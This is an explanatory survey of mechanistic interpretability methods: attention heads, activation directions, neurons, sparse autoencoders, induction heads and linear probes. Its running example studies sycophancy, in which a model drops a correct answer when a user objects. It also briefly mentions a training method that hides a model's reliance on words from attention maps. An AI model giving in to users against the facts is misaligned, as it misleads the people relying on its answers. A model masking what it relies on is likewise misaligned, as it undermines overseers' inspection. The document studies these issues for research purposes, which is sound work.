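# Attention heads, activation vectors and neurons as explanations of language model behaviour, and how to test them

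## The parts of a language model that explanations point to

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a score to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The scores depend on billions of numbers called weights, which are produced by a training procedure that developers write, rather than set by hand. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computation. Most of these explanations name one of three things: an attention head, a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while it processes a text), or a set of neurons.

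Researchers look inside a model because its outputs often don't show what caused them. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe a model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on something as shallow as the mention of a particular demographic group. A test set may not distinguish the two, but only the first is likely to generalize to new requests.

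### The residual stream and what writes to it

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as the embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position. Every layer then adds two more vectors, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). After n layers the stream at one position is

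x = e + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

where e is the embedding and A and M are the attention and MLP outputs. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final x into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them to probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this sum, and much later work relies on it. If the final vector is a sum, it makes sense to ask what each term contributed. But the terms are not independent. A₅ depends on everything that earlier layers wrote, so removing an early term also changes later ones. The formula also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in each layer. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this step is close to a linear map with a single scaling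 factor when the input is fixed, so the sum still holds approximately.

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel and whose outputs add up. GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million weights on which researchers still try out methods, has 12 heads in each of 12 layers. A head does two separable jobs. For the current position i and each position j up to and including i, it computes

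score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ · QK · xⱼ / √d

where QK is the product of the head's "query" and "key" matrices and d is the head's width, often 64 or 128. A softmax turns these scores into weights aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The head then adds to the stream at position i the vector

output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · OV · xⱼ

where OV is the product of its "value" and "output" matrices. The QK part settles where the head looks and the OV part settles what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues found a kind of error in one-layer models that follows from this split. The weight depends on both the source token and the current token, but the copied content depends on the source alone. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" likelier must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" likelier. The split matters for reading evidence too, because a picture of a head's attention weights displays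 only the QK half. A head can put nearly all its weight on a word and copy nothing from it that affects the answer.

The MLP works on each position separately. Neuron k has a vector of input weights vₖ and an output column wₖ, and

gₖ = σ(vₖ · x + cₖ),  M = Σₖ gₖ wₖ + b

where σ is a nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative values to zero, and b and cₖ are constants. A neuron's contribution is thus its activation gₖ times a fixed vector wₖ. The activation varies from token to token and the column never does. Many recent models compute the activation with an extra multiplicative gate, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, point out, but the contribution keeps the same form.

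A direction is a unit vector u that a researcher picks out in the space of activations and takes to stand for a concept. No piece of the model computes it. The projection u · x then measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation vector x, and adding a multiple of u to x should strengthen it. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions in this way. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

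Researchers look for arbitrary directions in the residual stream because its individual entries have no special standing. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which breaks this symmetry and gives the layer what the field calls a privileged basis. Researchers therefore also look at single neurons there, which may be meaningful, but this is not guaranteed.

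### Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. They make it harder to show that certain neurons produce a behaviour, because switching off a neuron that responds to a user's doubt may also disturb something unrelated to doubt.

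The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction spread over many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, with each feature absent four times in five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Features stored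 this way interfere, since one active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but the interference stays low because rare features seldom occur together.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

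A sparse autoencoder is the best-known attempt to undo the mixing. It is a separate network trained on activations recorded from a model, whose own weights stay unchanged. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers fᵢ, usually much longer than x and mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ, with one fixed direction dᵢ per entry. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of the fᵢ, which keeps most of them at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with lists of 512 to 131,072 entries. The entries, or learned latents, are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they are part of the autoencoder's description of the model, not part of the model itself. Mueller and colleagues class the method as correlational. The basic training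 objective does not include the model's later output, so a claim that a latent drives a behaviour needs a separate test.

### Three hypotheses about one behaviour

Suppose a user asks whether T. rex lived closer in time to Stegosaurus or to humans, and the model correctly answers humans. The user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model apologises and changes its answer. Researchers call this sycophancy: agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. The example comes from *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026). The researchers challenged Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on its answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. The model switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 21 percent of the questions and kept a right answer on 31 percent.

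One type of explanation is that a particular attention head makes the model abandon a correct answer when the user objects. If that is true, the head should take information from the user's objection when the model begins its second answer. The head's output should lower the correct answer's logit or raise a competing answer's, either directly or through later layers. Removing that output should make the model keep its first answer more often and barely change its answers to questions the user doesn't challenge.

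Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, make a claim of this kind about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found heads that carry a user's stated opinion to the last position of the prompt some layers before the answer forms there. Removing a small set of these heads eliminated most of the sycophantic answers and reduced accuracy only slightly on questions that came without an opinion. But in those prompts the user named a wrong answer ("I believe the answer is (B)"). When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten most influential early heads were also in the top ten for conversations in which the user proposed an answer, and several of the other six seemed to suppress the right answer. The claim "this head causes sycophancy" is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies what the user does.

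The second form is "this direction carries giving in". If so, the projection u · x should separate conversations in which the model switches from those in which it doesn't, including conversations not used to find u. The model should switch less often when u is subtracted and more often when it is added, roughly in proportion to the amount, while a random vector of the same length should have neither effect. Genadi and colleagues argue that such directions exist in the outputs of a few middle-layer heads. The behaviour needs a narrow definition here too, because *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement lie along distinct directions, and that each could be strengthened or weakened without affecting the others.

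If these neurons make the model give in, their activations should differ between cases where it switches its answer and cases where it doesn't. Scaling the activations down should make switching rarer, and scaling them up should make it more common. Scaling an equal number of random neurons from the same layers should have no such effect. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports part of this pattern. The rate at which models agreed with incorrect feedback generally rose with the scaling factor on a selected set of neurons.

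In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to pick the roughly 3 percent of units most predictive of sycophancy in two Gemma-2 models, then retrained only those. This is weaker support for the hypothesis than the title suggests, because retraining units can reduce sycophancy even if those units played no part in causing it. It is also doubtful that the units are neurons in the sense above, because the scores used to select them form a vector with the shape of the MLP's *input*, whose axes come from the residual stream and have no special status.

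### Logit difference

All these predictions require a measure of how strongly the model favours one answer over another. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival. In the example here, which uses invented numbers, the right answer to a multiple-choice question is (D), helium, and the user suggests (B), hydrogen.

| Run | Logit of D | Logit of B | Logit difference | Probability of D, if only D and B compete |
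|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 16 | 12 | +4 | 0.98 |
| User suggests B | 13 | 15 | −2 | 0.12 |
| User suggests B, one head's output replaced | 14 | 14.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the researcher replaces one head's output with its output from the first run. The model still answers B, so accuracy does not change, but the logit difference moves by 1.5 of the 6 points that separate the first two runs. Chen and colleagues report such results as a fraction, here (−0.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.25, where 0 means the replacement restored none of the original preference and 1 means it restored all of it.

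Logit difference suits transformers because it is a nearly linear function of the residual stream, which is a sum, so it splits into one direct contribution per head and per MLP. A part that raises the logits of D and B equally does not affect it, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out. The size of an effect on logit difference also does not depend on where the model started, whereas the size of an effect on probability does. One extra point of logit difference raises the probability of D from 0.12 to 0.27 in the second run, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 in the first. The choice of measure can change conclusions about real models. In experiments on GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of a subject's name appeared to play a larger role in factual recall when effects were measured by probability than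 by logit difference. The paper argues that probability can overlook parts that work against the right answer.

Logit difference compares only two answers, so it doesn't measure changes in any others. This matters when a user asks "Are you sure?" without naming an alternative, because the researcher has to choose one and the model may switch to a different answer.

### How much a result allows one to claim

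"This head is involved in sycophancy" can mean anything from the head's activity coinciding with sycophancy to a full account of a computation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) orders such claims on a ladder of five rungs. The table applies the ladder to claims about giving in and lists the kind of experiment that can support each rung.

| Rung | Claim about the part | Experiment |
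|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Its activity differs when the model gives in | Recording attention and activations |
| Decodability | Its activations predict giving in on new conversations | Training a probe (a small classifier) and testing it on held-out data |
| Intervention effect | Changing it changes how often the model gives in, by more than changing random parts does | Ablation (removal), patching (replacement) or steering (addition), with matched controls |
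| Specific causal contribution | The change affects giving in and largely spares other tasks | The same interventions, repeated on other tasks |
| Mechanistic role | It takes in this information, writes that, and these later parts use it | Patching between chosen inputs, tests on varied inputs, circuit tracing |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts methods by an older scheme, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. Huang's two lowest rungs both fall under association, and every higher rung requires changing the model's internal state.

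Observing a component is a poor guide to what happens when it is changed. Genadi and colleagues trained probes on the MLP outputs of Gemma-3 that detected sycophancy with up to 97.3 percent accuracy. When they steered the MLP outputs along the directions the probes had learned, the model's accuracy after the user's challenge was 39.6 percent, compared with 42.6 percent without steering. The same procedure on attention heads raised it to 53.6 percent. The MLP outputs contained information about sycophancy, but steering them did not control the behaviour. Observation can also miss a component that affects the behaviour. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), the head most specific to sycophancy did not stand out on any of six measures, most of them of its attention pattern, and was found only by ablation.

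Huang's own experiment reaches only the third rung. Removing five selected heads of GPT-2 small hurt a word-copying task far more than removing random heads did. It was unclear whether removing the selected heads hurt copying more than arithmetic (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun), so Huang does not claim that they contribute specifically to copying. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a similar result for neurons that predict false answers. Suppressing them as a group changes accuracy more than random baselines do, but the selection method picks representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, and others might have served as well.

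The opinion heads of Chen and colleagues reach a higher rung. Ablating them leaves ordinary accuracy largely intact, which is evidence for the fourth rung. Probes detect the user's suggestion in the heads' output but little trace of the right answer, and mostly the same heads matter when the user describes hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. These results establish a good part of the heads' mechanistic role, because they identify what the heads carry. A complete account would also trace the signal into the later heads that fetch the answer.

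Even an intervention can mislead if it is tested against the wrong control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines whether a cue that changes a model's decision also has a causal influence on the model's explanation of that decision. It tried three estimators: a sparse set of components that recovered most of an effect, a patch that visibly altered the explanation, and a direction that predicted almost perfectly on held-out data. Each gave a number that looked like causal evidence, but each failed the control designed to rule out a particular alternative account of its result. The paper treats passing such a control as necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim. Failing one means only that the claim is not established for the pathway tested, since the influence may run through another.

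## Observation: where heads attend, when neurons fire, and how they arise in training

The easiest way to study a head or a neuron is to run the model on some text and record what that part does. Because this doesn't change anything in the model, a recording can only show correlation, the lowest rung of Huang's ladder. Most hypotheses about heads and neurons still start this way. Recordings from many points in training can add evidence that isn't available from the finished model.

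### How an induction head works

The best-studied example is the induction head, which researchers at Anthropic first described in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Suppose a model has to predict the token that follows A B C A B. C is a good guess because it came after B last time. Two heads in different layers work together to produce this guess.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 3 it reads B and adds a vector to the residual stream that amounts to "preceded by B". Positions 2 and 5 get "preceded by A" in the same way, and position 4 gets "preceded by C".
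2. In the later layer, the induction head runs at position 5, where the token is B. Its QK matrix gives a high score to any position that carries "preceded by B". Only position 3 does.
3. The head's OV matrix copies the token at position 3, which raises the logit of C.

The procedure works for any A, B and C, including random tokens that never occur together in ordinary text. It needs two layers because score(i, j) depends only on the streams at positions i and j. Without an earlier head, the stream at position 3 contains C but no information about its neighbour.

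A picture of the attention weights shows part of this. For the induction head, it shows a bright spot on C, which is a fair summary of what the head does. For the previous-token head, it shows a diagonal stripe, but not that another head depends on it. The picture also doesn't show what causes the bright spot, since a different mechanism would produce the same spot. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) mentions evidence of such a mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous B and copies its *position*, and the induction head then attends one step further on.

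Some bright spots in an attention map show a head attending to a token but copying almost nothing from it. An induction head typically does this with the first token when the text contains no earlier B. Researchers call heads that do this attention sinks.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and measure it as the drop in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token. To find out whether induction heads produce most of this drop, they followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. They identified the heads by giving each model a sequence of random tokens repeated once. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current token the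 first time and raised that token's logit.

In-context learning arrived suddenly. Before the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, loss dropped by less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) between earlier and later tokens in the context. After about 5 billion, the drop was roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there. Induction heads appeared during the same part of training. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never acquired much in-context learning.

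The coincidence in time leaves other explanations open. Olsson and colleagues point out that other kinds of cooperating heads may form in the same window, and that large models have more room for them. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, against 200 of each small one, so the timing is less precise for the large models. A change in specific predictions is harder to explain without induction. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better during this window at completing the repeated name "The Dursleys". They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before. Induction would produce that mistake, whereas general improvement would not. However, this is a single passage, which Olsson and colleagues offer only as an illustration.

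They also changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier.

The strongest evidence comes from ablations, which cover only small models with one to six layers. Olsson and colleagues removed single heads more than 50,000 times. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, they consider the evidence clear that induction heads contribute, but only suggestive that they contribute the most. They ran no ablations on large models, and they rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as "medium" and correlational. Later researchers have proposed function vector heads as an alternative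 explanation for how models learn from examples in a prompt.

The ablations kept all later attention patterns fixed, so they could not detect how a previous-token head helps an induction head, which it does by changing where the induction head attends. Removing most other heads increased the measured in-context learning. Without such a head, the model predicts worse in general, leaving more errors for the context to correct, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better model.

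Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit research group, tested how complete the three-step account is in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced the attention weights of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the result with removing the head. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99 percent of the loss difference. For the induction head, a rule that matches one earlier token recovered about 65 percent, and adding a rule that matches two tokens in a row, as in A B C A B, raised this to about 75 percent. Even in a model this small, these rules therefore leave out about a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes.

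In larger models the label covers more varied behaviour. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in their 13-billion-weight model that scores high (0.85) on the attention criterion on random text but only 0.20 on copying. In a text that repeats itself in English, French and German, the head attends to the word to be translated next. They guess that later layers turn its output into the translated word. Anyone who looked only at the attention weights would take it for an ordinary copying head.

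### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about how much attention weights explain before they studied induction heads. The models in that argument were mostly text classifiers of an older type, the BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces one vector hₜ per word. A single attention mechanism then gives each word a weight αₜ, and the prediction is

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜ hₜ)

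where θ is a learned vector and σ turns the result into a probability. It was common to highlight the words with the largest weights and present them as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights fail two tests that an explanation should pass. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted, and different weights should give different predictions. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the model's attention fell on "waste". When Jain and Wallace constructed weights that emphasised "was" instead, the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Shuffling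 the weights at random changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

A likely reason is that a BiLSTM mixes information between positions, so the vector for "was" already contains much of the information about "waste". In simpler models that process each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's evidence on correlation but objected to their constructed attention weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the model that computes them and searched for a new set for each text. A film review has 179 tokens on average, and a binary classifier reduces them to one number, so you would expect many sets of weights to give the same number. Finding them doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that an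 explanation shouldn't have to be the only possible one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed other tests. In one, they fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. On two news datasets this lowered F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. The attention mechanism had hardly mattered there, so those datasets could not settle the question. In another test, they gave the weights to a small network that sees each word without its context. The weights should improve its predictions if they carry real information about which words matter. For comparison, they also trained an adversary, a complete model that makes predictions similar to the original's with attention as different as possible.

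| Weights given to the small network | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three of the four tasks, where the adversary's weights did much worse. On the anaemia notes the two did equally well, so a very different set of weights is just as informative for that task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the adversary to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get it to produce different weights.

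Neither side's results carry over directly to current models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the classifiers in the debate had one attention mechanism, while a transformer has many heads in every layer. By the middle layers, the stream at each position contains information from many other positions, so a large weight on "waste" doesn't mean that the head is using information about that word. The paper also describes a training method that makes a model put little weight on chosen words while it demonstrably relies on them. Low attention to a word is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores it if the developer had a reason to hide the model's reliance on that word.

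The dispute ended without a clear verdict. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), researchers now use attention maps to come up with hypotheses and interventions on heads to test them.

### Sudden capabilities and new attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues combined the two. They used Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from 154 points in training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs of each size that started from different random weights. For a given prompt, they searched for the first checkpoint at which the model's top prediction was right.

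One prompt was a string followed by all but the last token of the same string. All ten runs of the two largest sizes learned to complete it, while some runs of the smaller models never did. The point in training at which a model learned this varied widely between runs, but larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Over the same interval, heads that had spread their attention almost evenly developed clear previous-token and copying patterns.

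To test whether the new patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues ran the prompt through the later checkpoint, recorded one head's attention weights, and put them into the same head of the earlier checkpoint, which kept its own OV matrix. They did this for every head separately, then replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect together. This recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints, so what the heads *copy* must already have been largely in place, and the earlier model had not yet learned where to attend. No single head was enough. Predicting the repeated string, for example, required both a previous-token head and a copying head.

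Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then tested them on, so some gain was to be expected. Many of the heads with large effects, especially in early checkpoints, were turning into attention sinks. The researchers excluded these to focus on patterns they could interpret, which partly explains their finding that sudden capabilities come with interpretable patterns. The important heads also varied with the prompt. In the 410-million-weight models, of all the heads in the top 16 for either of two copying prompts, an average of 23 percent were in the top 16 for both, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. In the least consistent run, the two sets of 16 shared only 2 heads.

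Artificial tasks, where the right attention pattern is known, provide better evidence for the "bottleneck" interpretation. In one, a small transformer computes each output bit from a few particular input bits. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, it made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the right positions, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. It remains unclear whether attention limits more sophisticated capabilities in the same way, because the tasks are elementary and all the Pythia models in the study have fewer than a billion weights.

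### Describing neurons by what makes them fire

A neuron has no attention pattern, so researchers look at the texts that activate it. They usually run the model over a large corpus, record the neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages with the highest values. If these passages are all about, say, legal disputes, that becomes the neuron's description.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in 2023. One language model writes a description from the top passages. A language model then uses only the description and some text to predict how strongly the neuron will fire at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Here is an example with invented numbers for a neuron described as "fires on the word *because*".

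| Token | because | because | due | since | the | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from the description | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.68 over all six tokens, but it would be above 0.99 without "due" and "since". The neuron responds to words that introduce a cause, but its top passages would all contain "because". A test that used only those passages and some unrelated text would make a wrong description look nearly perfect.

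A single description also fits polysemantic neurons poorly, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes several for each neuron. Its system drafts a broad description from the top passages, splits it into single conditions, and groups similar conditions into clusters. It then rewrites each cluster's description for about five rounds, using earlier versions' scores as feedback. The rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every tested layer of three models, to between 0.39 and 0.66. These scores are correlations, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance in a neuron's activation, so even the improved descriptions leave most of the variance unexplained. The system found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, but these counts depend on how it clusters its own descriptions.

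Public databases contain many labels of this kind, and some are very inaccurate. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) describes a latent from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2. Its automatic label on the website Neuronpedia was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it fired on 47.5 percent of all inputs. The label may well fit the inputs that activate the latent most strongly, but these are a tiny and unusual part of everything that activates it.

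Even an accurate description of the texts that make a neuron fire would cover only half of the neuron's role, because it would predict the activation gₖ but give no information about the output column wₖ.

### When a shared word looks like two concepts

Ait Hou and Hwa's main finding, from April 2026, is that a neuron that seems polysemantic may just be responding to a particular word. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" will fire in a text about lending and in a text about rivers. Standard measures count these as two unrelated concepts, and the overlap tends to be attributed to superposition.

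To separate the two possibilities, they compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences whose target words were either the same or different and had either the same or different meanings. They used 407 ambiguous English words from a corpus in which human annotators had marked each word's sense. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion weights, a shared word with different meanings produced more similar activations than a shared meaning with different words. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

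Their summary measure divides this gap by the whole range between the extreme conditions:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

If a shared word adds w to the similarity, a shared meaning adds m, and the two effects are additive, then R = (w − m) / (w + m). For LLaMA-2-70B, R is 0.45, so a shared word adds about 2.6 times as much as a shared meaning. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which lowers the ratio w/m from about 6.5 to 1.8, as the model determines which sense of the word applies.

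This is partly expected, because the same word enters the model as the same embedding, and R for the raw embeddings is already between 0.71 and 0.89. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the MLPs add to the effect, since R is higher in the first layer than in the embeddings for the models that read from left to right. The difference is small in GPT-2 (0.735 against 0.713), and in the two models that read in both directions, R is lower in the first layer than in the embeddings.

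Shared words explain some apparent polysemanticity. Among pairs of inputs with ambiguous words that activated the same flagged neuron, about 57 percent shared a word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard score for GPT-2, only 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the flagged neurons were no longer classed as polysemantic. They call this a conservative lower bound, and they don't deny that superposition exists. Shared words can't account for the neuron that Bricken and colleagues describe, which responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text.

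Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem. Between 18 and 36 percent of the learned latents active on an ambiguous word failed to distinguish its senses, and in GPT-2 an autoencoder with four times as many latents did about as badly. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that such latents represent word forms. This is doubtful for the latent that fires on almost half of all inputs. It responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, but a latent that fires so often would do that whatever it represents.

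### From a recording to a hypothesis

The same design would help with the example of a user who asks "are you sure?". A neuron that fires on this question may respond to the user's doubt or to the word "sure". Without altering the model, a researcher can record the neuron on "make sure the oven is off", which has the word without the doubt, and on "that doesn't look right to me", which has the doubt without the word. If it fires only on the first sentence, that is evidence against the hypothesis that it represents doubt.

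Recordings can also rule out some claims about heads. A head that forms after a model has begun to give in to users cannot have started that behaviour. If a head gives no weight to the tokens of the user's objection, it cannot get information directly from them, although it may get the same information from a later position to which another head has copied it.

Confirming a claim by observation is much harder. Suppose a neuron passes the test with the oven, fires only on real objections, and first does so at the checkpoint where the model starts to change its answers. The model might still give in just as often without that neuron, because other neurons carry the same signal or because later layers don't use its output.

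## Reading activations: probes and lenses

A recording of one neuron can miss information that a model spreads over many. Probes and lenses read a whole activation vector. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one chosen property, such as whether the model is about to change its answer. A lens turns the vector into a ranked list of words and needs no labels. Like recordings, both leave the model unchanged, so on their own they reach only the lower rungs of Huang's ladder.

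### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and saves the activation vector h at one layer and one token position, often the last. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts. A common score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.

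A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of texts without the property from the average of those with it. This difference of means needs no training loop and works with as few as two texts, but it can point in a different direction from a trained probe. Suppose an activation has two entries, (s + n, n), where s is +1 or −1 depending on the property and n is large, unrelated noise. The difference of means is (2, 0), and scores along it still include n. A trained probe can find w = (1, −1), which cancels the noise and recovers s exactly. The probe detects the property better, but the difference of means is the change that the property makes to the activation.

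Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained linear probes at every layer of three models to identify how two words are related. At the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe recognised 98 percent of antonym pairs but only 74 percent of synonym pairs. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, so the probe couldn't rely on memorised words. Diera and Scherp then removed and inserted learned latents, which shifted the probe's output. They note that this doesn't show that the model's own predictions would change.

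### What high accuracy leaves open

An accurate probe shows that the property can be computed from the activations, but later layers may not use it, as the MLP probes of Genadi and colleagues suggest. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the label. Or the activations may do little more than identify the current word, and the probe may have learned which words go with which labels.

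In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for the last problem. They studied how ELMo, an older, non-transformer language model, represents parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence, and trained a second probe on these tags. Because the tags are random, the second probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy on the real labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones. If the probes score 90 percent and 60 percent respectively, selectivity is 30 points.

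| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have done nearly as well by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6 percent) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can more easily tell which word is present from the first layer, which helps it even if that layer represents little about grammar.

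Control tasks of this kind require the same words to appear in training and testing. If every conversation occurs only once, no probe can predict random labels for new conversations, so the comparison is uninformative. The random labels would have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as the topic. Even a selective probe can detect the wrong property if that property correlates with the real labels.

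Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. Imagine that a sender has the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.014 bits for p = 0.99. But the receiver doesn't have the probe at the start, so the two build it up in steps:

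L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on these labels, use it to encode and decode the next, larger block, retrain it on all the labels sent so far, and repeat. If a probe can learn the property from a few examples, the total code length L is small.

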